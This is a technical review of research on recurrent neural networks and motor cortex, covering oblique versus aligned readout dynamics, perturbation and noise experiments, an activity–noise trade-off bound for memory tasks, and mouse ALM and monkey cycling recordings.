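| | Push along the readout | Push along the first PC |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned network | Lasting change in the output | Lasting phase shift |
| Oblique network | Output jumps to about 80, then recovers fully | Lasting phase shift |

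Plots of the state show why some changes lasted. After three of the four pushes, Schuessler and colleagues found that the state returned to its original limit cycle, though sometimes at a different phase. The push along the aligned network's readout instead sent the state to a different attractor, another pattern of activity that the network can sustain. A network trained on the cycling task must sustain a rotation in each direction, so this switch may reverse the output's rotation.

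The jump to 80 is larger than the stated set-up implies. This network's readout vector has norm 1 and stayed fixed during training, so a push of 34 along it should change the output by 34. A jump to 80 would require a norm of about 2.3. In the aligned network, where the norm is 1/√256, the same push should change the output by about 2. The contrast between the networks concerns what happens after the jump, so it does not depend on the jump's exact size.

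The leak explains part of the recovery, since it alone would reduce a deflection from 80 to 1 in 4.4 time units. But the push was also large enough to disturb the rest of the network. Spread over 256 units, it shifted each unit by about 2 on average, enough to drive many of them into the flat part of tanh and temporarily distort the signals they sent. The network also has no external clock to correct its timing, so any net displacement along the limit cycle would have remained as a phase shift. The oblique network nevertheless resumed its old course at its old phase, which is good evidence that activity along the readout has little influence on the rhythm.

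Saxena and colleagues had already seen this pattern in 2022, in networks trained to generate the muscle activity of monkeys cycling at different speeds. They designed a "muscle-generation" perturbation along a readout direction, orthogonal to the top two PCs, and a "rhythm-generation" perturbation in the plane of those PCs, orthogonal to the readout.

The muscle-generation push caused a large immediate change in the output, which soon returned to normal at its original phase. The path in the top two PCs hardly changed. The rhythm-generation push had only a small immediate effect on the output but permanently shifted the phase of both the output and the leading activity. In these networks, a large ellipse in the top two PCs set the rhythm, and smaller signals at higher frequencies shaped each muscle's activity. The readout also depended partly on the ellipse, so the leading activity was not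 completely decoupled from the output.

The 2024 study compared small and large readouts, which Saxena and colleagues had not done, and found that only its oblique network behaved like the networks that generate muscle activity.

### Relative susceptibility across five tasks

To measure the difference more systematically, Schuessler and colleagues varied the time, size and direction of the pushes. In the cycling task, they pushed at times between t = 5 and t = 15, in random directions within the plane of either the two readout vectors or the two leading PCs. They computed the loss on the original task from t = 20 onwards, at least 5 time units after the push. By then, the leak alone would have reduced the immediate deflection to 0.7% of its original size.

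The loss depends on the size of the push, a. The relative susceptibility is the ratio of the areas under the two loss curves:

S = ∫L_out(a) da / ∫L_PC(a) da

An S of 1 means that perturbations along the readout and along the leading PCs do equal lasting damage on average. In all five tasks, S was close to 1 for aligned networks and much smaller than 1 for oblique ones.

The result for aligned networks follows almost directly from their geometry. If the readout vectors lay exactly in the plane of the leading PCs and spanned it, the two sets of pushes would be the same, and S would be 1 regardless of the dynamics. The oblique result is more informative, because the angle between two directions does not show which one affects later activity more.

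"Damage" also means something different in each task. If a cycling network still rotates perfectly but with a phase error δ, the mean squared error in each output is 1 − cos δ. A quarter-cycle shift gives an error of 1, and a half-cycle shift gives the maximum of 2. In a flip-flop network, a push can replace a stored value with its opposite, which gives a squared error of 4 in that output until the next pulse on the same input. S compares two directions within one task, so it can't be used to judge whether one task makes networks more fragile than another.

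The pushes also covered few directions. They did not include random directions in the full state space, so a low S does not show that the readout is better protected than an arbitrary direction. They also did not separately test low-variance directions orthogonal to the readout, which make up most of the 512 dimensions. Activity along these directions has no immediate effect on the output but could still influence it strongly later.

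Single pulses in small networks are also a limited guide to experiments on brains. A network that recovers from one brief pulse might still fail under a longer disturbance, such as an experimenter silencing some of its neurons for a whole movement. Real circuits can have strongly non-normal connections, which allow a small displacement to grow for a while before it decays. Schuessler and colleagues left the effects of such biological constraints to future work.

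### Testing whether a leading component is idle

The leading PCs of an oblique network may contribute little to the output at each moment but still sustain the dynamics that later output depends on, so a low readout weight does not show that a component plays no part in the computation. In the cycling example, the two leading PCs reconstruct almost none of the output, but pushing the activity along the first PC permanently changes the output's timing.

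To show that a leading PC is idle, a researcher would have to remove its activity throughout the trial, or replace it with unrelated activity, and find that the output stayed the same. The result would hold only for the conditions tested. A single push along the PC is not enough, because the output may recover because the network has restored the activity it needs there. A lasting change in the output would show that a large displacement along the PC can affect the output, but not that the task requires the PC's normal activity.

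Perturbations along the leading PCs had lasting effects, which suggests that these components influence the output. Schuessler and colleagues did not remove or replace the activity of any PC, so their experiments could not have shown that a PC has no such influence.

Hawes and Nolan (2026) ran a test of this kind in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*. They used reinforcement learning to train networks to move along a virtual track and stop in a reward zone. On half the trials no cue marked the zone, so the network had to work out its position from its speed. Hawes and Nolan then held chosen PCs at fixed values on every time step, and passed the altered state to both the output layers and the next step of the recurrent network.

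In the main example, a network of 512 units, fixing PC 1, 2 or 4 at zero impaired the task. PC 3 seemed important only when the distribution of the network's movement speeds differed from that in training, so a test limited to the training conditions would not have revealed its importance. A component's share of the variance was a poor guide to its importance. PC 6 contained just 4.1% of the variance, but fixing it reduced performance on trials without a cue by 93%.

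Hawes and Nolan also used the leading PCs to steer the network. When they held PCs 1 and 2 at values that normally occurred far from the reward zone, the network did not stop anywhere. When they used values from the zone or just before it, the network stopped all along the track. Activity stayed within its usual range throughout, so the effects probably did not come merely from forcing the network into unfamiliar states. But the output passed through several nonlinear layers, so they did not assign these networks a correlation ρ or directly test the aligned and oblique regimes.

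Removing one direction at a time can miss activity that the network needs, because other directions may contain the same information. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this in ten networks of 256 tanh units trained on the context-dependent decision task. They used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each of the two signals, motion and color. The R² values were 0.77 and 0.76, respectively, yet removing either direction at every time step changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

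Removing several dimensions together had a much larger effect. Saha and colleagues searched for a group of dimensions sufficient for each decision, without requiring the groups to be orthogonal. Removing the motion group reduced accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, about the level of guessing, while accuracy on color fell only to 84%. Removing the color group mainly reduced accuracy on color. A convincing test of whether PCs are idle should therefore remove them in groups as well as singly.

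Replacing activity at only one moment is a weaker test. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports such a test in networks trained to navigate. The researchers started a network from a state that already contained a learned solution, which reduced the most common time to converge from about 250 steps to 50. They ranked dimensions of this state by canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions along which two sets of data are most strongly correlated. Randomizing all but the top dimensions left this time at 50 steps, whereas randomizing the top ones returned it to about 250. The network therefore needed no information from the lower-ranked dimensions of its starting state. Activity along them could still matter later, because the intervention changed only the starting state.

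### Noise along the readout

Process noise pushes the state in every direction at every moment, so fluctuations provide another test of a network's dynamics. Schuessler and colleagues ran their trained networks repeatedly under the same task conditions and subtracted the average path, x̄(t), from each trial:

δx(t) = x(t) − x̄(t)

They then measured the variance of δx along the leading PCs, the readout and random directions. For the cycling networks, they sampled 100 combinations of the first two PCs, 100 combinations of the two readout vectors and 1,000 random directions in the full state space, all scaled to length one.

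In both aligned and oblique networks, the fluctuations were much larger along the leading PCs than in random directions. This result was not guaranteed, because the researchers computed the PCs from the average paths, which exclude the fluctuations. They attribute the larger fluctuations to positive feedback, which sustains the main activity and also amplifies noise along it.

Schuessler and colleagues divided the variance along the readout by the variance in random directions. The ratio was well above 1 in aligned networks, because their readout overlaps with the leading PCs. It was below 1 in oblique networks in all five tasks, as expected if training creates a negative feedback loop along the readout. This comparison provides the random baseline that the push experiments lack.

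An oblique network can have a noisier output than an aligned one even if its ratio is lower, because the output noise is the variance along the readout direction multiplied by the squared readout norm. Suppose the ratio is 10 in an aligned network and 0.5 in an oblique one, both with 512 units and readouts of their initial size. In units of the variance along a random direction, the output variance is 10/512, or about 0.02, in the aligned network and 0.5 in the oblique one, which is about 25 times larger. Noise suppression only partly offsets the noise amplification caused by a large readout.

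The suppression also developed slowly, as the linear theory predicts. Schuessler and colleagues found that in a cycling network with a large readout, the error in the average output fell quickly, while the variance took many more training steps to decline.

*Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) describes another way, besides negative feedback, that training can reduce output noise. It applies to networks whose noise enters before a saturating activation function. A unit near saturation transmits less of the variation in its input, so training to match fixed targets favors keeping units near saturation. The average output then depends on the noise level, and removing the noise can shift it.

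This mechanism cannot act directly at the readout of the 2024 networks, which takes the states before they pass through tanh. Saturation could still change how much noise the units send to one another. A ratio below 1 might therefore arise partly because the recurrent weights amplify noise less along the readout than in random directions, without opposing it. Two measurements would separate these explanations. Negative feedback would reduce the variance along the readout below its level under the leak alone, and it would make a small push along the readout decay faster than it would under the leak alone. The push would have to be much smaller than 34, because saturation weakens the feedback.

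## Low-variance activity that drives later output

The 2024 study applied its single pushes along the leading PCs or the readout, so they left most low-variance directions untested. In October 2026, Qian and Pehlevan analysed a memory task in which such directions can matter most, because activity that accounts for a tiny share of the variance determines the later output.

### A memory task with two costs

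A linear network receives one brief pulse of size s and must output the same number after a delay τ:

dx/dt = −x + Wx + w_in s δ(t),  z(t) = w_out·x(t)

The pulse, δ(t), sets the state to s w_in at t = 0. After that, x(t) = s e^(At) w_in, where A = W − I combines the recurrent weights and the leak. The network solves the task if

w_out·e^(Aτ) w_in = 1

The output is unconstrained at all other times. Many networks meet this condition, and Qian and Pehlevan looked for those that minimize E_x + λE_W. The activity penalty, E_x, is the squared length of the state, integrated over all time and averaged over stimuli with a variance of 1. The weight penalty, E_W, is ‖W‖² + ‖w_in‖², and λ sets how strongly weights are penalized relative to activity.

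The readout norm was fixed at 1 because a network could otherwise make its activity arbitrarily small by shrinking its input weights and compensating with larger readout weights.

For an output of 1, the identity z = ρ‖w_out‖‖x‖ then requires ρ‖x‖ = 1 at the readout time. The smallest state that satisfies this has length 1 and points along the readout. Each unit's activity is only about 1/√N, as in the marginal solution. A large readout therefore goes with aligned activity here, because large activity is penalized and noise is not yet taken into account.

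### One persistent mode or a chain

If the penalty on weights is very large, the best recurrent matrix is W = α w_out w_outᵀ, a single mode that feeds back onto itself. For delays longer than one time constant, α approaches 1, so activity along the readout barely decays. The input, readout and recurrent weights all share one direction.

Gradient descent on the output error alone, starting from small weights, leads to the same alignment. For delays longer than two time constants, however, training raises α above 1 unless the researcher caps α. Activity then keeps growing after the readout time, and the loss does not penalize this growth.

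A persistent mode is expensive in activity because it stays active for the whole delay. The cheapest single mode along the readout has an activity cost of eτ, or about 2.72τ. Qian and Pehlevan proved that no network of N units can go below τ/N, and that a chain of modes comes within a constant factor of this limit:

dx_i/dt = −a x_i + k x_(i+1)

The modes form a chain, and mode 1 is the readout direction. Each mode decays at rate a and receives input of strength k from the mode behind it. If k is much larger than a, a small signal entering far back in the chain grows at every step, reaches the readout at about time τ and then dies away. Spreading the input weights over the whole chain makes the peak sharper. With N modes, a = N/τ and a very large k/a, the activity required approaches πτ/N. For 50 modes this is 0.063τ, about 43 times less than the best single mode requires.

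Such temporary growth in a network whose activity eventually decays is called transient amplification. It depends on a non-normal weight matrix, which in practice means one whose eigenvectors are not at right angles. The growth cannot be predicted from the chain's eigenvalues, which all equal −a and indicate only decay. In earlier work on such transients, *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, Bondanelli and Ostojic (2018) studied how a network can represent a stimulus by the path its activity takes before settling. Qian and Pehlevan also built another efficient design from many oscillations that add up to a sharp peak at the readout time.

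A long chain needs strong connections, so the best length depends on λ, the coefficient on the weight penalty. For a chain of m modes, the activity penalty scales as τ/m and the weight penalty, before multiplying by λ, as m³/τ². Balancing the two gives a best length proportional to λ^(−1/4) τ^(3/4), so λ has to fall by a factor of 16 for the chain to double in length. These exponents apply only to chains of this form. When Qian and Pehlevan optimized the weights numerically in networks of 30 or 50 units, they obtained chain-like matrices with some added feedback, and the rank again rose as λ fell.

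Despite this growing complexity, the dimension of the activity stayed of order 1 for every λ, because the signal is much larger in the last mode than in the modes before it. Dimension here is measured by the participation ratio, which is the squared sum of the variances along the PCs divided by the sum of the squared variances.

### Variance and influence in a two-mode chain

The effect of a push on the later output is again its dot product with the vector q, called the adjoint. In this linear network,

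q(r) = e^(Aᵀr) w_out

where r is the time remaining until the readout. At r = 0 it equals the readout weights, and it then follows dq/dr = −q + Wᵀq, which is the network equation with every connection reversed. The direction of q is the one in which a small push has the greatest effect.

The smallest possible chain, in which an early mode x₂ drives a readout mode x₁, shows how far q can differ from the activity. Let τ = 1, a = 1 and k = 27.2 (ten times e). The stimulus enters only the early mode, with an input weight of 0.1. A stimulus of 1 then produces x₂ = 0.1e^(−t) and x₁ = te^(1−t).

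| Time | Activity, early mode | Activity, readout mode | Effect of a unit push, early mode | Effect of a unit push, readout mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 8.2 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last two columns give the change in the output at t = 1. If positive and negative stimuli are equally common, the readout mode accounts for 99.7% of the variance over the whole trial. The correlation ρ is 0.999, the first PC lies about two degrees from the readout weights, and one PC is enough to capture the activity and reconstruct the output. By every measure in the 2024 study, this network is strongly aligned.

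At the start of the delay, the stimulus is present only in the early mode, and a push along that mode changes the output 27 times as much as an equal push along the readout. Keeping only the first PC would preserve the output almost perfectly but discard the activity that produced it. Similarly, in the numerically optimized networks, when activity was penalized, the modes with the greatest influence during the delay were not those with the most variance.

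### Why low activity means high sensitivity to noise

In each row of the table, multiplying each mode's activity by the effect of a push along it and adding the results gives 1. The same is true of every linear network that solves the task:

q(τ − t)·x(t) = w_out·e^(A(τ−t)) e^(At) w_in = 1

Here x is the response to a stimulus of 1. The state covers the first part of the delay and the adjoint covers the rest, so together they span the full τ. Since a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, ‖q‖‖x‖ is at least 1 throughout the delay. Making the state ten times shorter therefore raises the minimum sensitivity tenfold.

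Integrating over the delay and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Qian and Pehlevan's bound,

E_x · E_q ≥ τ²

where E_q is the integral of ‖q(r)‖² over all r from zero to infinity. This quantity also determines the effect of process noise. If independent white noise of variance σ_η² per unit time enters every unit, the output at time τ has a variance of

σ_η² ∫₀^τ ‖q(r)‖² dr

which is at most σ_η²E_q. With σ_η = 0.1 and τ = 1, the output of a persistent mode fluctuates by about 0.10. The output of the two-mode chain fluctuates by 0.78, almost as much as the stimulus it is supposed to recall. In longer chains with k greater than a, E_q grows exponentially with the number of modes.

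To penalize noise as well, Qian and Pehlevan added γE_q to the quantity they minimized. When the penalty on weights is nearly zero, the best networks come close to the bound, with E_x ≈ √γ τ and E_q ≈ τ/√γ. For γ = 0.01, the activity penalty is a tenth of that for a persistent mode over the delay, and the output variance is ten times as large. Modes outside the readout now have appreciable activity, and the dimension of the activity grows along with the rank of the weights.

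The noise penalty also aligns the directions of high variance with those of high influence. The two sides of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality are equal only if x(t) and q(τ − t) stay proportional, so near the bound the activity lies along the directions that most affect the output. In the two-mode chain, these vectors are 82 degrees apart halfway through the delay, and E_x E_q is 343, although the bound requires only 1. A large mismatch between variance and influence thus makes a linear network more sensitive to noise than its low activity alone requires.

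All this concerns the absolute size of the fluctuations, which matters when the task fixes the size of the signal. If only the signal-to-noise ratio matters, amplification can be the best strategy, because it enlarges both the signal and the noise. Ritter and Chadwick (2026) optimized working-memory networks for both noise robustness and energy efficiency. Qian and Pehlevan point out that these networks, which were scored by signal-to-noise ratio, also developed high-dimensional, non-normal dynamics, in the form of rotations.

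### How the mismatch differs from oblique dynamics

Oblique dynamics concern the current output, whereas Qian and Pehlevan's mismatch concerns how present activity affects future output. The mismatch can be extreme even when ρ is close to 1.

| | Decoupled oblique network | Linear network with costly activity |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation ρ | About 1/√N | Close to 1 |
| Current output from the leading PCs | Poor reconstruction | Nearly perfect reconstruction |
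| Role of low-variance activity | Produces the current output | Determines the later output |
| Effect of noise on the solution | Noise in training produces it | A penalty on noise weakens it |

A high ρ therefore means that the leading PCs contain the output, but they may not contain the computation that produces it. D_fit,90 has the same limitation because it also compares activity and output at the same moment.

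In both lines of work, robustness requires larger activity. In the 2024 networks, noise made small, marginal states grow, and this growth reduced the output's fluctuations. Qian and Pehlevan's bound gives a reason to expect the same trade-off in linear networks. However, the 2024 networks became robust through saturation and feedback, which a linear model with a fixed input pulse does not describe.

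### Nonlinear networks

Qian and Pehlevan tested whether the trade-off holds in networks of 80 tanh units. The stimulus was either 1 or −1, and the output had to match it throughout a window after the delay. The loss combined a heavily weighted output error with penalties on activity and weights. They trained for 500,000 steps from each of five random starting points.

When weights were heavily penalized (high λ), the networks stored the two stimuli in two stable states, as trained memory networks commonly do. Below a critical λ, these states disappeared. The networks instead followed precisely timed paths with high activity only around the readout window, and the rank of their weights increased roughly as a power of 1/λ. Networks with less activity also made larger errors under noise. The exact bound does not hold for nonlinear units, but the integrated squared length of q still varied roughly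 inversely with the activity penalty.

Saturating units could have kept their stable states at any λ, so the loss of those states shows that a bias toward low activity can keep a network from using an available, more robust mechanism.

### A model of mouse motor cortex

Qian and Pehlevan used these results to explain a puzzle about the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), an area that mice need to hold a planned movement in memory. In the standard experiment, a mouse hears one of two tones, waits 1.2 seconds and licks left or right after a go cue. While it waits, ALM activity along one direction, the choice direction, predicts which way the mouse will lick. Activity along other directions differs little between left and right trials, yet along some of them it appears to influence the decision more.

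The model has 128 units with positive firing rates and a readout with norm 1 and a trainable direction. The recordings constrained the model only by requiring its output to reproduce the average activity of real ALM neurons along the choice direction. Qian and Pehlevan trained 20 networks for each combination of seven values of λ and three noise levels, for a total of 420.

The first test compared the networks with data left out of training. The networks were trained on data up to 0.1 seconds after the go cue and tested on the following half second. When activity was heavily penalized in training, the output decayed too soon, and when weights were heavily penalized, it stayed constant. Only networks with intermediate values of λ predicted the recorded time course reasonably well. Networks trained without noise also failed to keep a stable choice signal when the go cue came late or not at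 all, whereas real ALM activity remains stable on such trials.

The main test was a set of pushes early in the delay. Qian and Pehlevan estimated coding directions for the tone, the choice and the response from the difference between right and left trials. The residual directions were the PCs of the activity orthogonal to all three. They pushed the state along each direction at three times, in both trial types and with 12 signed strengths, for a total of 72 pushes per direction. A push counted as a flip if the final output differed from the opposite trial's output by no more than a quarter of the normal left–right difference. The flip rate is the fraction of pushes that counted as flips.

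As the penalty on activity increased, the networks developed both residual directions with high flip rates and recurrent weights that were high-rank and non-normal. Networks trained with noise and intermediate values of λ matched ALM best overall.

The flip rates were not part of the training target, so their agreement with ALM is evidence for the account. But the evidence is qualitative, and λ could be adjusted until the model resembled the data. The penalty on activity is also debatable, since it is lowest when neurons are silent. Qian and Pehlevan acknowledge that the penalty may instead apply to departures from a normal level of activity, and that they do not know which local learning rules could build chain-like connections.

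### Stimulation experiments in mice

In a study published in 2021, Kayvon Daie and colleagues used light to activate groups of fewer than ten ALM neurons in mice performing a memory task. Daie told Medical Xpress (2021) that activating neurons that seemed to belong to one memory sometimes drove the opposite action.

In *Feedforward amplification in recurrent networks underlies paradoxical neural coding*, Daie, Fontolan and colleagues (2023) proposed that low-variance activity can drive later output because it is transiently amplified. They used ALM recordings to estimate how strongly a unit of activity would influence the mouse's choice. The difference between left and right trials grew as activity passed through a sequence of directions. Early directions had little selectivity for the choice but a large predicted influence on it, while late directions had high selectivity but little predicted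 influence. As a result, a neuron's selectivity correlated only weakly with its estimated influence, and many neurons that preferred one choice were predicted to push the animal towards the other.

In the two-mode chain, for example, suppose a neuron's activity is 0.5x₁ − 0.1x₂. Halfway through the delay, a stimulus of 1 gives it an activity of 0.41, so it appears to favor positive stimuli. But exciting it by one unit at the start of the delay changes the output by 0.5 × 0.37 − 0.1 × 10, or about −0.82. The neuron's response mainly reflects the large readout mode (x₁), while its effect on the output comes mainly from its small negative weight on the early mode (x₂).

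Daie and colleagues then used the light-stimulation experiments as a test. Activity along the early directions triggered a sequence of activity along the later ones and biased the animals' behavior in the predicted way. This is the most direct evidence in the ALM work described here that weakly selective activity can alter a decision, because the experimenters intervened in living animals and measured their behavior.

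### Decisions in networks fitted to recordings

Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues used a different approach and reached a similar conclusion in *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* (preprint November 2025, revised April 2026). The animal data in the first version are recordings of 7,884 ALM neurons from 28 mice. The researchers made all the new perturbations in networks fitted to these recordings, so a "changed decision" means that the simulated activity ended near the opposite choice.

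Each unit in a fitted network represents one recorded neuron. The recurrent weights have the form UMUᵀ, as in the mean-field model of a stored value, but U has about ten columns. Three columns are coding dimensions, again for the tone, the choice and the response, and the rest are residual dimensions. Training adjusted U and M so that the network reproduced each neuron's average activity on correct left and right trials.

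Explained variance was a poor guide to how many dimensions the network needed. A network with three dimensions accounted for nearly 90% of the variance, but its dimensions were about 80 degrees from the coding directions measured in the data. Expanding it to 12 dimensions raised the explained variance only to 97%, but brought the coding dimensions much closer to the measured ones. Performance on held-out data was best with 10 to 12 dimensions.

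Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues then applied 100-millisecond inputs along each dimension during the delay and withheld the go cue. After a perturbation along the choice dimension, activity usually returned to its original course. Perturbations along a few residual dimensions often flipped the choice, although each of these dimensions accounted for only 1–4% of the variance. The choice dimension became more sensitive later in the delay. The linear theory predicts the same change, since the adjoint turns towards the readout as the remaining time shrinks.

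Residual activity is the activity outside the three coding dimensions. Those dimensions accounted for only about 20% of the variance in the recordings, so residual activity contained most of the variance and is not the same as trailing activity. Some of the influential residual dimensions resembled the average activity over both trial types, or a signal that ramps up before the movement. Each influential dimension had a small share of the variance and little or no selectivity for the choice.

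The fitted networks were strongly non-normal. The matrix M averaged 0.78 on the Henrici index, which is 0 for a normal matrix and 1 for one whose eigenvalues are all zero. The strongest amplification occurred along residual dimensions, but it was temporary. Without a go cue, the networks settled into one of two stable states, one for each choice. The mouse recordings support this part of the model, because on trials in which the go cue came after 1.8 seconds instead of 1.2, activity along the choice direction had already levelled off by 1.2 seconds. ALM may therefore combine transient amplification with a stable memory, which were alternative mechanisms in Qian and Pehlevan's tanh networks.

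Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues found that perturbations in random directions outside the fitted dimensions had no effect on the choice, and they take this as evidence that the fitted dimensions are the causal ones. This control is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model's construction made a null result likely. Weights of the form UMUᵀ transmit nothing from activity at right angles to the columns of U, so such a perturbation can affect the rest of the network only through the units' nonlinearity.

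The researchers also fitted a network to individual trials from one session with 102 simultaneously recorded neurons, and it explained about 60% of the variance in held-out data. Each trial had its own constant input, inferred from the recordings during training. A decoder could use these inputs to separate correct from incorrect trials with more than 90% accuracy. In the simulations, inputs restricted to the coding dimensions did not reliably produce errors, but adding residual components did. Another model included 1,932 neurons from the thalamus, which exchanges signals with ALM, and perturbing its thalamic units gave a similar result. The errors were observed in mice, but the inputs used to explain them are part of the model and were not measured in the brain.

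Fitting average activity also leaves the connections uncertain, as the driven and independent versions of the four-unit network show. The results held across different random starting points and numbers of dimensions, and in both hemispheres, so they are unlikely to be an accident of training, but all the fits could still share a bias. Daie and Karel Svoboda co-wrote both ALM studies, so the two are not fully independent.

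Perturbing small groups of neurons in mice could test the model more directly. In the simulations, perturbing the 20 to 30 neurons that contributed most to an influential residual dimension abolished the difference between left and right trials and flipped the choice. Perturbing the same number of choice-selective neurons reduced the difference only while the input lasted. During the delay, the residual group fired at about 4 spikes per second and differed by only 0.3 spikes per second between left and right trials, compared with 14 and 15, respectively, for the choice-selective group. Experimenters can target groups of this size with light, but the main model pools neurons from 176 recording sessions, so no single mouse contains the whole group. They would first have to find neurons with the same role within one animal.

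## Alignment measured in recordings from motor cortex

The main reason to look for oblique dynamics in the brain is an experiment that Russo and colleagues published in 2018. *Neural Dynamics and the Geometry of Population Activity* (Russo, 2019) describes it in full. Two monkeys turned a pedal by hand to travel through a virtual landscape, whose color indicated whether to pedal forwards or backwards. The researchers recorded 103 neurons in one monkey and 109 in the other, in primary motor cortex and the adjacent premotor area. They also recorded muscle activity at 35 and 29 sites, respectively.

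The arm has to lift before it pushes in forward cycling, and push before it lifts in backward cycling. The path traced by the first two PCs of muscle activity therefore rotated in opposite directions in the two conditions, while the path for neural activity rotated in the same direction in both. Hand velocity also reverses with the pedal, so the older theory that motor cortex encodes hand velocity cannot explain why the neural path kept its direction.

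A weighted sum of the neurons' activity still reproduced muscle activity with R² values of 0.80 and 0.78 on held-out data. Predicting the neurons' activity from muscle activity gave R² values of only 0.54 and 0.50. The neurons' activity therefore reflected most of the muscle activity, along with much else.

### Low tangling

Russo attributes the extra activity to a requirement on any network that generates its own dynamics. The present state of such a network largely determines the next one, so two similar states should not lead to very different futures. A path that violates this principle is called tangled, and the tangling at time t is

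Q(t) = max_t′ ‖ẋ(t) − ẋ(t′)‖² / (‖x(t) − x(t′)‖² + ε)

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Q is large if the state at some other moment, t′, is nearly the same but heading somewhere else.

Muscle activity can be tangled because muscles follow commands from elsewhere. For example, the biceps and triceps may contract together at two different moments, with the biceps relaxing after one and the triceps after the other. Motor cortex was less tangled than the muscles at 99.9% of moments in one monkey and 96.6% in the other. The same difference appeared in monkeys reaching for targets and in mice that walked and pulled a lever. Tangling was less consistently low in somatosensory cortex and much higher in visual cortex, where incoming stimuli can make the same state lead to different later activity.

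An example from the same work shows how activity outside the output can reduce tangling. Suppose a network must produce the outputs cos t and sin 2t, which trace a figure of eight. The path crosses itself at t = π/2 and t = 3π/2, where the state is the same but the direction of travel differs, so the state of a network with only these two signals would not determine which way to continue. Adding a third signal, β sin t, separates the two moments by a distance of 2β and leaves the outputs unchanged. The ratio in the formula for this pair is then about 1/β², which is 100 for β = 0.1 and 1 for β = 1. When the researchers trained networks to follow such paths, those with larger β and less tangling tolerated more noise.

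They also tried to predict the neural activity from this principle. Starting from the recorded muscle activity, they searched by optimization for activity that was as untangled as possible while still allowing a weighted sum to recover the muscle signals. This raised the similarity to the neural recordings to about halfway between that of the muscle activity itself and a perfect match. In 156 of 200 solutions, the planes of forward and backward cycling overlapped, and in 152 of those, the activity rotated in the same direction for both.

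However, low tangling alone does not determine the leading activity. A simulated population that combined muscle activity with its rate of change also had fairly low tangling, but it lacked the large circular paths seen in the neurons. In further support of the network account, Saxena and colleagues found that their networks, which generated the muscle activity of pedaling monkeys, accounted for the responses of single neurons better than the muscle activity itself did.

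Low tangling favors particular shapes, such as circles that turn the same way, so individuals should resemble one another. If the leading patterns partly survive from before training, as Schuessler and colleagues suggest, individuals should differ. Both monkeys showed such co-rotation, which fits the low-tangling explanation better, but two animals are too few to decide between the two explanations.

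### Estimating the readout from behavior

Measuring ρ requires readout weights, and nobody can observe the weights by which motor cortex moves an arm. Schuessler and colleagues estimated them from behavior by ridge regression. For each output z, such as the horizontal velocity of the hand, the method finds the weights w that minimize

Σ_t [z(t) − w·x(t)]² + α‖w‖²

where x(t) lists the firing rates at time t, and both z and x have their averages over time removed. Cross-validation chooses the penalty α by testing the fit on held-out data. For the cycling and reaching data, the researchers shifted neural activity and movement by 100 milliseconds relative to each other, which improved the fit.

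In PC coordinates, the solution is

w_k = c_k / (λ_k + α/P)

where c_k is the covariance between the output and the projection on the k-th PC, λ_k is that PC's variance, and P is the number of time points. Without the penalty, a PC with little variance receives a large weight whenever it helps the fit. A larger penalty shrinks these weights most, which tends to raise ρ. The measured alignment therefore depends partly on α.

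The length of the estimated weights is also arbitrary, because it depends on the units of velocity. Using centimeters per second instead of meters per second makes the weights 100 times larger without changing ρ. Recordings of natural movement can therefore show how well the activity and the estimated readout align, but not whether the readout is large or small in the sense that matters for trained networks.

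A good fit also does not show that the brain uses the fitted readout, because velocity can be decoded from activity that was not designed to represent it. Russo decoded hand position and velocity from the optimized activity described above, which was derived only from muscle recordings and a requirement for low tangling. R² was 0.97 for position and 0.94 for velocity, almost the same as for the real neurons (0.98 and 0.93). When the decoder was fitted to one pedaling direction and tested on the other, R² was near zero or negative for both the optimized and the real activity.

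In brain–computer interface (BCI) experiments, a monkey moves a cursor on a screen through the activity of its motor cortex. The experimenter sets the weights that turn this activity into cursor velocity, so the readout that moves the cursor is known, even though motor cortex may have other outputs. The decoder typically first reduces the activity to its dominant shared patterns and then converts these patterns to velocity.

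### The 2024 reanalysis

Schuessler and colleagues applied their measures to seven public data sets from monkeys. Two came from the pedaling experiment, one from each monkey. Two more came from the Neural Latents Benchmark, a collection of recordings for comparing analysis methods. In one of these, monkeys pointed at a series of random targets, and in the other, they moved a hand through a maze on a screen. The remaining three came from BCI experiments. The output was always a velocity with two components, so the number of outputs set the same upper limit on ρ for every data set.

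| | Cycling | Reaching | BCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sets | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Form of the data | Trial averages | Single trials | Single trials |
| R² of the fitted velocity | 0.97–0.98 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.83 in the one set without known weights |
| Correlation ρ | 0.04–0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17–0.23 |
| D_fit,90/D_x,90 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.03–0.06 in the two largest sets |

For two of the BCI datasets, the researchers had the true weights and confirmed that regression recovered them. For the third, they had only the filtered cursor velocity. The filter also uses past velocity, so a weighted sum of current activity cannot fully reproduce its output.

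On both measures, the BCI data were at the aligned end and the cycling data were at the oblique end. This ordering also held when the researchers decoded position, acceleration or muscle activity, although the values varied considerably.

The chance value is 1/√N, where N is now the number of recorded neurons. For the 103 and 109 neurons in the cycling experiment, it is about 0.10, and the measured values are below that. The maze data had 162 neurons and a chance value of 0.08, so the measured 0.13 is moderately above chance. The BCI values would match chance only with about 19 to 35 neurons, and such experiments usually record more. By this comparison, only the BCI readouts clearly overlap with the dominant activity more than random readouts would.

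A value below chance might suggest that the brain actively keeps its main activity away from the output, but regression can produce it too. Let f_k be the share of the activity's variance in the k-th PC, and s_k the share of the output's variance that comes from that PC. For a single readout with no weight on directions without variance,

ρ² = 1 / Σ_k (s_k/f_k)

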